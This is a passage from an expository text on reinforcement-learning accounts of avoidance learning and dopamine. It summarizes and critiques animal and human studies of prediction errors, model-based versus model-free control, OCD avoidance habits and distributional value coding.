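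Animals also learn to avoid shocks when their response does not end the warning signal, and even when there is no signal. Rats can learn to put off shocks that arrive at fixed intervals. Mowrer's theory can explain this if the passage of time serves as the signal. It is harder to explain with his theory how people learn to avoid things that have never hurt them. In one experiment, people learned to group arbitrary symbols into two sets. One symbol from the first set was then followed by a shock unless they pressed a button. They also pressed the button for other symbols in that set, although no shock had followed those.

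### Relief as a prediction error

Temporal-difference learning keeps Mowrer's two stages but uses a prediction error as the reinforcer. An agent with an actor and a critic first learns that the tone has a negative value. When it then acts and no shock comes, the outcome is better than the critic predicted. *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine and defence, describes how this positive prediction error can train the actor.

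Suppose a shock counts as −10, everything else counts as 0, and there is no discounting. After many pairings, the critic values the tone at −10. The rat then jumps in time and reaches the safe side, which is worth 0. The prediction error is

0 + 0 − (−10) = +10

which is as large as if the rat had unexpectedly found food worth 10. The actor becomes more likely to jump. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic raises the value of the tone to −9, so the next jump produces an error of +9. After ten jumps the tone is worth about −3.5, and after twenty it is worth about −1.2. It does not matter whether the tone stops when the rat jumps, only that the rat reaches a better state than the tone had led it to expect.

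The reinforcement therefore fades as the fear fades, but the rat keeps jumping because an error of 0 leaves the actor unchanged. If the rat fails to jump after twenty successes, and the shock is still on, the error is −10 − (−1.2) = −8.8. This makes the rat less likely to stay put next time and lowers the tone's value again.

If the experimenter switches the shock off, the rat has little chance to notice. Suppose the effort of jumping has a value of −0.5. The tone's value settles near −0.5, so any trial on which the rat stays put produces an error of +0.5. These errors slowly make staying put more likely, but a rat that jumps on 99% of trials experiences only one in every 100 trials.

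### Untested expectations and safety signals

A learner with a model of its environment would persist for a different reason. Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed in 1973 that an animal learns to expect a shock if it does not respond and no shock if it does. Each successful jump confirms the second expectation without testing the first. In the example, a rat that looks ahead calculates −10 for staying and −0.5 for jumping. It would still calculate the same values after 200 jumps, even if the shock had been off for the last 199.

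Blocking the response helps separate these explanations. According to Krypotos and colleagues, faded fear can return when an animal meets the warning signal and cannot make its usual response. The simple critic in the example cannot explain this, because its value for the tone is only −0.5 by then. An animal that expects a shock unless it jumps should be afraid as soon as it cannot jump. If nothing bad happens while the response is blocked, avoidance declines. This is why therapists who treat compulsions ask people to enter a feared situation without doing what they usually do to feel safe.

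Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, describe a woman who avoided coffee shops because she believed that everyone in them was well dressed and would mock her appearance. With her therapist's encouragement, she stood outside one for an hour and recorded what people wore. Most were dressed casually, which gave her the courage to start going in. In model-based terms, she had lowered her estimate of how likely she was to be ridiculed if she entered in casual clothes, so entering became less unattractive before she had tried it. Moutoussis and colleagues add that avoidance can protect a mistaken belief from correction but cannot make it stronger. Avoidance therefore helps to explain why a fear lasts, but not how it grew.

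Another possible reinforcer is a safety signal, a cue that reliably means no harm is coming. It may be a light that comes on after a successful response, or the sight of the other side of the barrier. Rats learn to press a bar faster if pressing gives them access to a safe place than if it only prevents the shock. *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (Fisher and Urcelay, 2024) reports five experiments that looked for the same effect in people. Pressing the space bar at the right moment prevented an unpleasant outcome and produced a safety signal. In the test, participants saw two new, ambiguous cues and no longer received the unpleasant outcome. Responding to one cue produced the safety signal, while responding to the other produced nothing or, in some experiments, a different signal. Fisher and Urcelay conclude that safety signals reinforce avoidance in people.

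*Safety Learning in Anxiety, Pavlovian Conditioned Inhibition and COVID Concerns* points out that a safety signal may also preserve the original fear. Suppose an animal adds up the predictions of all the cues present. The tone predicts −10, and the light that follows a jump predicts +10. The total is 0, so when no shock arrives, there is no error to learn from. The tone keeps its value of −10 as long as the light's prediction accounts for the absence of shock. A person who carries a tranquilliser on every flight may stay afraid of flying for the same reason, since they can attribute each calm journey to having the pill with them.

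### Innate defences and loss of control

All these theories assume that the animal can learn any response equally well, which is false. Rats quickly learn to run to avoid a shock but are slow to learn to avoid it by rearing up on their hind legs. Robert Bolles argued in 1970 that frightened animals fall back on a few innate defences, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, and that what looks like rapid avoidance learning is often one of these. Krypotos and colleagues also report that people who had seen one shape paired with shocks were quicker to move away from it than toward it in a later computer task. The experimenters had removed the electrodes by then, and moving away did not make the shape disappear sooner, so nothing had reinforced the movement.

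Innate defences can also make things worse. *Safety out of control* mentions squirrel monkeys that reacted to shocks by pulling at a leash on their collar. They could not stop, even though the experimenters had arranged for pulling to bring the next shock sooner. Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan (2016), in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, simulated a similar trap. A simulated rat learned to press a lever when pressing always prevented a shock, but when the best available action worked only one time in five, the warning cue stayed so negative that it triggered freezing. Freezing always led to a shock, which made the cue more negative still. Although this was a model rather than an experiment, it shows how an animal could know the best response and fail to make it.

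Dogs that have received inescapable shocks are later slow to try to escape shocks even when they can. They may have learned that nothing they do makes a difference, or they may freeze more. Either way, a failure to avoid harm is poor evidence that an animal lacks the relevant values or environment model.

### Whether avoidance is model-based

Revaluation tests can use harm as well as food. *Safety out of control* describes experiments in which rats that had learned to avoid a shock received it together with a painkiller such as morphine. Afterwards they avoided the shock less, so they were not relying purely on stored action values. People pass similar tests, as in de Wit and colleagues' experiment in which a wrist was disconnected from the source of the shock.

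Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, designed a task to vary which method works better from moment to moment. On each trial, a participant chose left or right twice. The first choice led to one of four pictures and the second to one of four coloured coins. The number on the coin was the number of painful shocks the participant received on the back of the hand: 0 for red, 4 for grey, and 1 or 2 for yellow and blue.

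On "flexible-goal" trials, every coin brought its usual number of shocks. The red coin was always best, so stored values were good enough. On "specific-goal" trials, a coloured box appeared on the screen, and only the coin of that colour kept its usual number. Any other coin brought 4 shocks. If the box was blue, for example, the usually harmless red coin became as bad as the grey one. The box's colour changed at random from trial to trial, so each specific-goal trial was in effect a small revaluation test.

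Fifteen people took part, two of them women. Wang and colleagues set the strength of the shocks so that each person rated them 5 out of 10 for pain. Participants first practised for 100 trials without shocks, then played 48 short blocks. In some blocks, each choice led to one result 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while in others the two results were equally likely. Participants did not know which kind of block they were in.

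### Arbitration by reliability

Wang and colleagues analysed the choices with a model that Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty developed in 2014 for a version of the task with money. The model contains a model-free learner, a model-based learner and an arbitrator that gives more control to whichever learner has recently been more reliable.

The model-free learner updates the value of each choice by temporal differences, with shocks as negative outcomes. The model-based learner keeps an estimate T of how likely each choice is to lead to each result. After every step it calculates how surprising the result was:

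state prediction error = 1 − T

If the model-based learner gave a picture a 90% chance, its error is 0.1 when that picture appears and 0.9 when the other one does. It then adjusts its estimates. When a coloured box appears, it also marks every coin of the wrong colour as worth 4 shocks and works backward from the coins to find the best choices.

The arbitrator judges the model-free learner by the usual size of its recent errors:

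Ω ← Ω + η × ( |prediction error| − Ω )

Here Ω (omega) is the expected size of an error, whether positive or negative, and η (eta) sets how fast this expectation changes. The smaller Ω is, the higher the model-free learner's estimated reliability. The arbitrator estimates the model-based learner's reliability from its state prediction errors, ignoring those below a threshold. As the two reliabilities change, control shifts gradually between the learners, with a built-in preference for the model-free learner when they are equally reliable. The final value of a choice is a weighted mix of the two learners' values, as in the two-step task, but here the weight changes from trial to trial, whereas the two-step task's weight w is fixed.

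Suppose Ω is 0.5 and the model-free learner is then wrong by 3 shocks three times in a row. Ω rises to about 1.2 if η is 0.1, and to about 2.5 if η is 0.4. The arbitrator with the higher η therefore treats the model-free learner as unreliable much sooner, and switches control to the model-based learner after a short run of bad luck.

### Pain compared with money

Participants used both methods. A model-free account fitted their choices better when the arbitrator gave control to the model-free learner (p < 0.001), and a model-based account fitted better when it gave control to the model-based learner (p < 10⁻⁸). This is reasonable evidence that people switch methods to suit the demands of an avoidance task, as they do in tasks for money.

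Wang and colleagues then compared their six fitted parameters with those from the 2014 study. Only η differed reliably, and it was larger for pain (p = 0.009). They infer that people switch between model-based and model-free learning more readily when avoiding pain than when seeking money, but they did not observe more switching directly. The parameters that set how fast control shifts between the two kinds of learning were similar in both studies, and a simple correction for testing six parameters would raise the p-value to about 0.05.

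People also did worse with pain than with money on flexible-goal trials in the unpredictable blocks. Wang and colleagues think that participants reacted to runs of bad luck by switching to planning when they should have relied on stored values. However, at the second choice, participants picked the better option less often than they would have by guessing, so they must mostly have pressed the button that was best in the predictable blocks. Someone who kept pressing that button would make the same mistakes without switching method.

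A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the people who played for money did so in a brain scanner at another laboratory, while those who received shocks sat at a desk. Wang and colleagues accept that the setting might explain the difference, and call the result provisional until someone tests pain and reward in the same people. The task also does little to resolve the original puzzle of avoidance, because participants who succeeded saw a red coin marked 0, much like a safety signal, instead of experiencing nothing.

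### Planning around unseen outcomes

People can also avoid harm on routes where they have never seen an outcome. Wise, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation*, had 28 people choose paths through a map of 14 pictures. Two paths led to two different end pictures, each with a changing chance of a shock, and participants saw the result each time. On 28% of trials, they chose between two other paths to the same end pictures without seeing the results. A purely model-free learner would never learn which of these other paths was safer, but a learner that knew the map could use what it had learned about the end pictures.

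Wise and colleagues gave each person a score, from 0 for choosing at random on the hidden trials to 1 for choosing as well as on the other trials. Scores varied widely but were unrelated to how many mistakes people made in tracing the paths, so people with low scores seem to have known the map without using it much. Someone with a successor representation would also know which end picture each hidden path leads to, so the task does not require step-by-step look-ahead.

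Participants had six seconds to plan before each choice, while the researchers recorded the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity. The researchers had already trained a program to recognise each person's response to each picture, so they could detect a similar response when no picture was on the screen. On the hidden trials, people with higher scores showed a stronger response resembling the end picture they were about to choose (p = 0.007). The ordinary trials showed no such link, but the difference between the two kinds of trial was not significant. The result supports the idea that these people brought the end picture to mind when they needed it, but does not show that they did so only then.

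After participants saw an outcome, their brain activity resembled the response to the end picture they had not chosen. Responses to the pictures along the paths also tended to occur in reverse order, and this pattern was stronger after a shock than after a safe result. People may have been updating their estimate of the alternative, which would make sense in this task because one end picture tended to be safer when the other was more dangerous. This reverse ordering did not depend on which path people had chosen, so it is hard to say what purpose it served. The experimenters had also told participants to think through the sequence while planning, which may have encouraged some of this activity.

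### How avoidance spreads

An animal would not live long if it had to be hurt by every kind of snake before avoiding it, so learners have to extend what they know about one danger to others that resemble it. *Value generalization in human avoidance learning* (Norbury, Robbins and Seymour, 2018) measured how far people do this. Participants saw flower-like shapes that differed only in how spiky they were. Two shapes were dangerous and one was safe. A few trials used shapes that were similar to the dangerous ones but never followed by harm. The 26 people tested in the laboratory risked a painful shock, and the 482 tested online risked losing 10 cents.

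Participants could press a button to be safe on any trial, but every five presses led to one extra shock or the loss of 10 cents. In the laboratory, a dangerous shape brought a shock 80% of the time if the person did not press. Each press added the equivalent of a fifth of a shock, so pressing was worthwhile even when the shape was probably safe, as long as the chance that it was dangerous exceeded 25% (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2).

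People pressed for the harmless lookalikes on 22% of trials in the laboratory and 63% online. Some of this must have been confusion, because the researchers had chosen the laboratory shapes so that each person could tell them from the dangerous ones only about 75% of the time. Confusion alone could produce a rate close to 22%. To find out whether anything else was involved, the researchers compared three models. In the first, people only confused the shapes. In the second, each outcome also changed the value of similar shapes, and the less similar the shape, the smaller the change. The third also let bad and safe outcomes spread by different amounts.

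The third model fitted best in both groups. The fitted width of the spread was 0.75 for shocks and 0.03 for safe outcomes in the laboratory, and 0.70 and 0.06 online. People therefore generalized from one shock to a whole range of shapes, but from a safe outcome to little more than the shape they had just seen. Avoidance then keeps them from correcting the mistake, because a person who always presses when a harmless lookalike appears never finds out that it is harmless.

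In the online group, people with more anxious personalities spread bad outcomes more widely. The width was about 11% greater for each standard deviation of anxiety, a small effect. It was 23% smaller for each standard deviation of apathy, which the researchers had not expected and want others to replicate. Total scores for obsessive-compulsive symptoms did not predict the width.

### Unpleasant surroundings

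Threats unrelated to a choice may also affect how people learn from it. Sebold, Garbusow and colleagues (2019), in *Reward and avoidance learning in the context of aversive environments*, gave 54 men, all aged 21, a two-step task in four versions. The men tried to win 20 cents in two versions and to avoid losing 20 cents in the other two. The options appeared in front of a picture of something neutral, such as a lamp or a basket, or something unpleasant, such as a dead animal or a filthy toilet.

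Unpleasant pictures made the men's choices more model-free when they were avoiding losses and less model-free when they were seeking rewards (p = 0.041 for the combined effect). In the fitted model, this effect came from λ, the parameter that sets how strongly the final outcome affects the value of the first choice. The pictures had no detectable effect on model-based learning. This would fit the idea that signs of danger strengthen learning about what to avoid and weaken learning about what to approach.

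Sebold and colleagues describe their evidence as tentative. They could not show that the pictures affected model-free learning more than model-based learning, and the unpleasant pictures were also more arousing than the neutral ones. In an exploratory analysis, only men who reported some symptoms of depression showed the effect. The men had also played the reward version twice before, so some may have learned simple rules like those Akam and colleagues describe, which would make their choices hard to classify.

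### Avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash their hands or check a lock many times, often knowing that it is unnecessary. Most compulsions are attempts to prevent something bad, so researchers have asked whether they are avoidance habits. Claire Gillan and colleagues tested this in *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014), with 25 patients and 25 people without the disorder. Participants learned to press pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist, so responding to its warning signal no longer served a purpose.

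Both groups could hold back the pointless response after brief training, but after much longer training, patients made it more often than the comparison group. The groups did not differ in how well they understood the task, how strongly they expected a shock when asked after the test, or how much they sweated at the warning signals. Neither a mistaken belief that the wrist was still in danger nor unusually strong fear therefore seems likely to explain the result. People who made the pointless response tended to report an urge to make it.

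It is less clear that the patients had stronger habits, because they may instead have been worse at suppressing a habit that everyone had formed. Their success in the first test suggests that their control was not generally weak, but they may have needed more control once the response was well practised, or may have been more tired by the time of the second test. De Wit and colleagues also found that a similar procedure does not reliably produce habits in healthy people. The patients' results also do not show whether they relied on stored values or on repetition alone.

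### Distaste for harmful acts

Most people also avoid harming others. In 2013, Fiery Cushman (*Action, Outcome, and Value*) and Molly Crockett (*Models of morality*) separately proposed that this reluctance comes partly from model-free learning. A child who hits someone may see the victim cry, and may then be told off. After enough of these experiences, hitting acquires a negative stored value, and the child dislikes the act itself without having to work out its consequences. Crockett also gives a role to Pavlovian reactions, which make people recoil from an action when they expect harm.

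Both apply this idea to two well-known moral dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it is acceptable to flip a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead. Most think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one person to save five. Model-based evaluation favours acting in both cases, since four more people survive. But pushing someone resembles acts that have turned out badly before, while flipping a switch does not. If a person averages a model-based value of +4 and a stored value of −10 for pushing, the result is −3, and they refuse. If the stored value for flipping a switch is 0, the result is +2, and they flip it.

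Cushman and colleagues had already tested for a dislike of harmful actions in *Simulating murder* (2012). Some participants carried out acts that looked violent but that they knew were harmless, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer or firing a fake gun at the experimenter. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third made similar movements that did not look harmful. Blood vessels tightened most in the people who performed the pretend violence, a reaction that often accompanies stress.

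This resembles a revaluation test. The participants knew that the action no longer caused harm, but they still reacted to it, as they would if they had stored a negative value for it. Those who only watched reacted less, which suggests that seeing the act was not enough to explain the reaction.

Other explanations remain. Swinging the hammer may make people imagine the injury more vividly than watching does, in which case they are reacting to an outcome. They may feel embarrassed to do such a thing in front of a stranger, or worry about what it says about them. Some may not have been fully convinced that the experimenter was safe. The stored-value account also needs a source for the value, since hardly anyone in the study can have learned about shooting somebody from experience. The value would have to come from milder acts, such as hitting, or from what people had seen and been told.

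The experiment measured a bodily reaction, not a choice. Participants performed the acts, so the results do not show that the reaction would stop anyone from doing something they had decided was right. A stricter test would teach people that an arbitrary movement, such as turning a dial, hurts another person. The experimenter would then disconnect the dial, let participants confirm that it was harmless without turning it, and see whether they were still reluctant to turn it.

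## Value signals in the brain

Researchers often can't tell from an animal's choices alone how it made them, so they have also looked for values and prediction errors in the brain. Recordings show what a neuron's activity correlates with but not what that activity does, because a neuron may track a quantity that nothing else in the brain uses. To test what the activity causes, experimenters switch neurons on or off at chosen moments and see whether the animal learns or behaves differently.

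### Dopamine and prediction errors

Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine into the striatum, the frontal cortex and other areas. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared temporal-difference learning with recordings of these neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a reward for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the reward. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the reward. If the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, the neurons' firing fell below its usual rate when the reward would have come.

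These patterns match the temporal-difference prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the reward is juice worth 10 and there is no discounting. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so it expects about 0 beforehand.

| Event | Reward now | Value of what follows | Value expected | Error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before training | 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 | Burst |
| Light after training | 0 | 10 | 0 | +10 | Burst |
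| Juice after training | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | No change |
| No juice after training | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | Dip |

The burst at the light best distinguishes temporal-difference learning from a rule that compares only the reward received with the reward expected. That rule would give an error of 0 at the light, because the monkey has not received anything yet. The temporal-difference error is positive because the monkey now expects more reward than it did before the light.

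The dip came more than a second after the light, with no other event to trigger it, so the brain must keep track of the time since the light came on. Schultz and colleagues assumed that the brain represents the light as a series of signals, one for each moment after onset, and learns a separate weight for each. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how it does this. The match with the theory was also imperfect because the neurons responded to new stimuli for the first few presentations, whether or not a reward followed.

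The recordings are evidence of a prediction error, but they don't show which method produces the prediction or what the brain learns from the error. Many researchers took the result as evidence of model-free learning, but the equation allows V to be either a stored value or one computed with an environment model. In this task, both would be 10.

### From correlation to cause

In 1997 there was already some evidence that dopamine affects learning. Rats will press a bar to stimulate pathways linked to dopamine neurons, and rats given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press for food. But an electrode also excites other neurons near its tip, and a drug that acts for a whole session may reduce a rat's willingness to press as well as its ability to learn.

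Optogenetics is more precise. Experimenters give dopamine neurons a light-sensitive protein, then activate or silence them for a second or so with light from an implanted fibre. In *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction*, Dudman reports that stimulating the neurons at the time of reward, even at natural strengths, can be enough to establish and maintain reward-seeking.

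Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, object that such experiments do not generally test learning in situations where a natural prediction error would occur. The results are also hard to interpret, because a rat that responds more to a cue after stimulation may have stored a higher value for the cue or learned more firmly what the cue leads to.

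### Links between neutral cues

Sensory preconditioning separates these possibilities. A rat first experiences two neutral cues in sequence, such as a tone and then a light, with no reward. The experimenter later pairs the light with food and then presents the tone alone. If the rat looks for food, it must have connected the tone to the light and the light to the food. Simple temporal-difference learning gives the tone no value, because all values and rewards were 0 when the tone was paired with the light.

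In *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) used this procedure to test what dopamine does. Rats first learned that cue A led to cue X. A new cue, C, then appeared together with A before X. Rats normally learn little about C, because A already predicts X and so X is not surprising. When the experimenters activated dopamine neurons at the transition to X, the rats learned that C led to X, and once X had come to predict food, they looked for food when C appeared. In a second experiment, suppressing the neurons during the transition between two neutral cues prevented normal learning of the link between them.

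The stimulation might still have made C valuable in itself. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues tested this by measuring conditioned reinforcement, an animal's willingness to work for a cue alone. Stimulation made rats go to the food cup more in response to the cue, but did not make them work for the cue itself. Another experiment used an overlearning effect, in which rats respond less after 48 pairings of two neutral cues than after the usual 12. Extra stimulation should increase responding if dopamine adds value, but bring on the decline sooner if dopamine strengthens the link between the cues. They report that stimulation sped up overlearning without adding value.

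Studies using other methods also support a broader role for dopamine. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded natural dopamine release in two parts of the rat striatum and found that it correlated with errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, paired the second cue with a mild shock instead of food. Rats learned less about the link between the neutral cues when a drug given beforehand blocked either D1 or D2 dopamine receptors. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented the cue after the reward. Inhibiting dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue abolished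 what rats normally learn from this order.

These findings and the 1997 result could both hold if dopamine signals errors in predicting events of all kinds, including rewards. A brain could learn a successor representation from such errors. But the dopamine neurons in the monkey recordings responded in much the same way to different rewards. A uniform burst could indicate that something unexpected had happened, but other neurons would have to signal what it was.

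### Salt and bodily need

Salt-deprived rats approach a lever that predicts salt they used to find disgusting. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recorded how dopamine neurons respond when such rats taste salt. Six rats heard a five-second tone and then received sugar water on three-quarters of trials and salty water on the rest. When the rats had enough salt in their bodies, sugar raised the neurons' activity and salt lowered it below baseline. A day after a drug had depleted their salt, salty water produced a large peak in activity, higher than the peak for sugar.

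Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, tested mice when they were thirsty, then short of salt, then thirsty again, and found that dopamine responses to plain and very salty water reversed completely depending on what the mice lacked. When the mice were thirsty, water raised dopamine activity, while very salty water raised it briefly and then pushed it below baseline. When they were short of salt, salty water raised activity and plain water lowered it. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, followed the same pattern.

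Ozawa and colleagues reproduced these responses with a model that defines reward as movement toward the body's ideal state. If a mouse is 10 units short of salt and a drink supplies 3, the shortage falls to 7 and the reward is +3. If the mouse already has the ideal amount, the same drink leaves it with 3 units too many and the reward is −3.

These results rule out a dopamine signal with a fixed value for each taste, but they don't show look-ahead. The animals responded to liquid already in their mouths, so a model-free learner would respond in the same way if its reward depended on its bodily state. The tone in the rat experiment came before both liquids, so the experiment could not test whether a cue for salt had changed in value. The mice had also had at least three days of practice drinking salty water while short of salt.

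Dopamine does not seem to cause the change in taste either. Verharen and colleagues found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not alter how much salt the rats drank. Silencing the area reduced their drinking, but salt-depleted rats still licked the salty water about 320 times in an hour and plain water about 4 times. Verharen and colleagues conclude that the change arises elsewhere and that dopamine neurons detect it. Ozawa and colleagues add that dopamine activity may partly reflect how vigorously an animal licks.

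### Looking back for causes

Temporal-difference learning works forward, from a cue to the reward that may follow. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a different account of dopamine, in which animals work backward from important events to their likely causes. According to *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, when a reward arrives, the animal compares how strongly it remembers a cue at that moment with how strongly it remembers the cue on average. If its memory of a bell averages 0.8 in strength at rewards and 0.2 overall, the difference of 0.6 marks the bell as a possible cause.

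The animal must then turn this into a forecast. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* gives the conversion, which is Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

If a bell comes before 90% of rewards but rings three times as often as rewards arrive, the chance that a reward follows the bell is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3.

For this to work in a changing world, the animal has to estimate all these quantities over the same past period. It should therefore learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, and experiments have found that the learning rate rises in proportion to the time between trials. If trials come ten minutes apart instead of one, the animal should learn about ten times as much from each. A temporal-difference learner with a fixed learning rate would not show this, although a theorist could add a rule that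 adjusts the rate.

Critics have tested the backward-looking account by giving animals extra rewards, which weakens their response to a cue. Under this account, it should not matter whether another cue announces the extra rewards, because the original cue does not precede them either way. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weakened the response more, and argued that animals must be looking forward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat the two cues as partly the same. An announced reward would then still follow "a cue" and so weaken the original association less. This is plausible, but it needs independent evidence of how far the animals in that experiment generalised between the cues, because without it the theory could fit either result.

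### Action prediction errors

The update in the earlier rule for value-free habits depends on 1 − H(chosen), where H is the habit's strength. This term is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly its habit predicted it. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.17 as the habit's strength rises from 0.5 to 0.83, whatever reward follows.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this error in mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, and went left or right for a reward. In the ventral striatum, dopamine responded to reward much as the 1997 theory predicts. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine hardly responded to reward but rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording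 site.

The response in the tail shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning. It was also smaller if the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the response to the same movement grew, as expected when the sound no longer predicts the action. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the response.

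Greenstreet and colleagues then tested whether the signal influences choices by stimulating dopamine release in the tail as mice chose. The mice increasingly favoured the stimulated choice over a session, but stimulation did not affect their choice on the same trial. Stimulation when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and mice did not prefer a place where they received stimulation. The signal therefore seems to strengthen the link between a sound and an action without acting as a reward.

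In a simulation, an agent with only action prediction errors kept choosing at random because it reinforced its own random choices. An agent with reward prediction errors learned the task, and an agent with both learned it faster. The mice showed a similar division of labour. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but consistently affected choices once the mice were right on more than about 65% of trials.

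This is the best evidence that the brain has a signal suited to forming habits without values, but it is less certain that the signal is only about actions. *Nigrostriatal dopamine pathway regulates auditory discrimination behavior* reports that dopamine in the auditory part of the mouse striatum responds to tones, and more strongly to ambiguous ones. Greenstreet and colleagues found no response to sounds that mice heard at other times, but threats raised dopamine in the same region of the same mice. Separate groups of neurons may carry the action and threat signals. A devaluation test would help show whether the action signal forms habits, since mice that rely on the tail of the striatum should keep making a well-practised choice when they no longer want the reward.

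### Single neurons in the two-step task

In 2011, brain scans of people doing the two-step task suggested that prediction errors in the striatum mix model-based and model-free values, but a scanner averages over huge numbers of neurons. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026) recorded 661 single neurons while two macaques did a version of the task. The neurons were in two prefrontal areas (the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex) and two parts of the striatum (the caudate and the putamen).

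The monkeys chose between pictures with a joystick, and the transitions had the same 70% and 30% probabilities as in the human version. After the second choice, a symbol showed the monkey what it would get: a lot of juice immediately, a little juice after a short delay, or no juice and a long delay. Each second-stage option kept its outcome for five to nine trials before it could change. Planning earned slightly more reward than relying on stored values in this version. With the three outcomes scored as 2, 1 and 0, simulated model-based agents earned 1.30 per trial, model-free agents 1.24 and random agents 1.00. The monkeys used both methods but relied more on the model-based one.

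All four areas carried information about rewards and transitions, but in different forms.

| Area | Neurons recorded | Encoded only the model-based value | Encoded both values | Most distinctive signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate | 240 | 30% | 18% | Strongest response to rewards and transitions |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 187 | 19% | 4% | Weaker versions of the same signals |
| Caudate | 115 | 23% | 8% | Response like a prediction error; values reversed after rare transitions |
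| Putamen | 119 | 24% | 5% | Response like a prediction error |

Chance alone would make about 10% of neurons seem to encode only the model-based value and 1% seem to encode both values, and every area exceeded both percentages.

Neurons in the caudate and putamen fired more after a good outcome, but less if the previous outcome had also been good. Prediction errors follow the same pattern. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and an option starts with a value of 0. If the first outcome is 2, the value rises to 1, and a second outcome of 2 produces an error of +1. If the first outcome is 0, the value stays at 0, and a second outcome of 2 produces an error of +2. Neurons in the anterior cingulate responded more slowly and, on average, fired less after better outcomes.

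In this task, both methods update the value of the second-stage option with the same error, so the striatal response does not show that the learner is model-free. The stronger evidence of model-based evaluation comes from the first choice. Neurons in the anterior cingulate and caudate combined information about the last trial's choice, transition and reward, which a planner needs to decide whether to switch. Individual neurons in the anterior cingulate began to reflect model-based values 280 milliseconds before the two pictures appeared, but did not reflect model-free values until 170 milliseconds after.

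After a common transition, the firing of caudate neurons rose more with the value of the picture the monkey had chosen than with the value of the other picture. After a rare transition, it rose with the value of the unchosen picture and fell with the value of the chosen one. This is consistent with planning, because a rare transition takes the monkey to where the unchosen picture usually leads.

A common transition affected neurons in much the same way as a high reward, with a correlation of about 0.5 in every area except the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where it was 0.33. Miranda and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons reflect the structure of the task, but this result is more ambiguous. Monkeys usually pick the picture that tends to lead to the better options, so common transitions usually take them to those options. A critic that stored a value for each second stage would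 therefore respond to common transitions in the same way.

The monkeys had also trained for a long time before the recordings, so they may have learned simple rules like those Akam and colleagues describe. Miranda and colleagues accept that their apparently model-based signals could be predictions about hidden states of the task, which a model-free learner then uses. They also found less model-free activity in the striatum than they had expected. Recordings from two monkeys can't settle what these areas do, but some causal evidence comes from mice, in which inhibiting the anterior cingulate impairs the use of transitions but not of rewards.

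### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In the theories so far, a value is a single number, the average expected reward, which leaves out information an animal might need to judge a risk. In distributional reinforcement learning, different neurons learn different predictions, and together they represent the whole range of possible rewards.

The neurons can do this by learning at different rates from good and bad surprises. Suppose a cue brings a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. A neuron with equal rates settles at 5. A neuron that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles at 7.5, because at that point a win raises its prediction by 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 units and a loss lowers it by 1 × 7.5 = 7.5 units. A neuron with the opposite bias settles at 2.5.

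In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in two monkeys that chose between cues with different chances of reward. They analysed neurons that behaved as if they encoded prediction errors, including 41 of the 213 they recorded in the anterior cingulate. For each neuron, they found the cue value at which its firing crossed its average. An optimistic neuron has a high crossing point because only a better cue exceeds its prediction.

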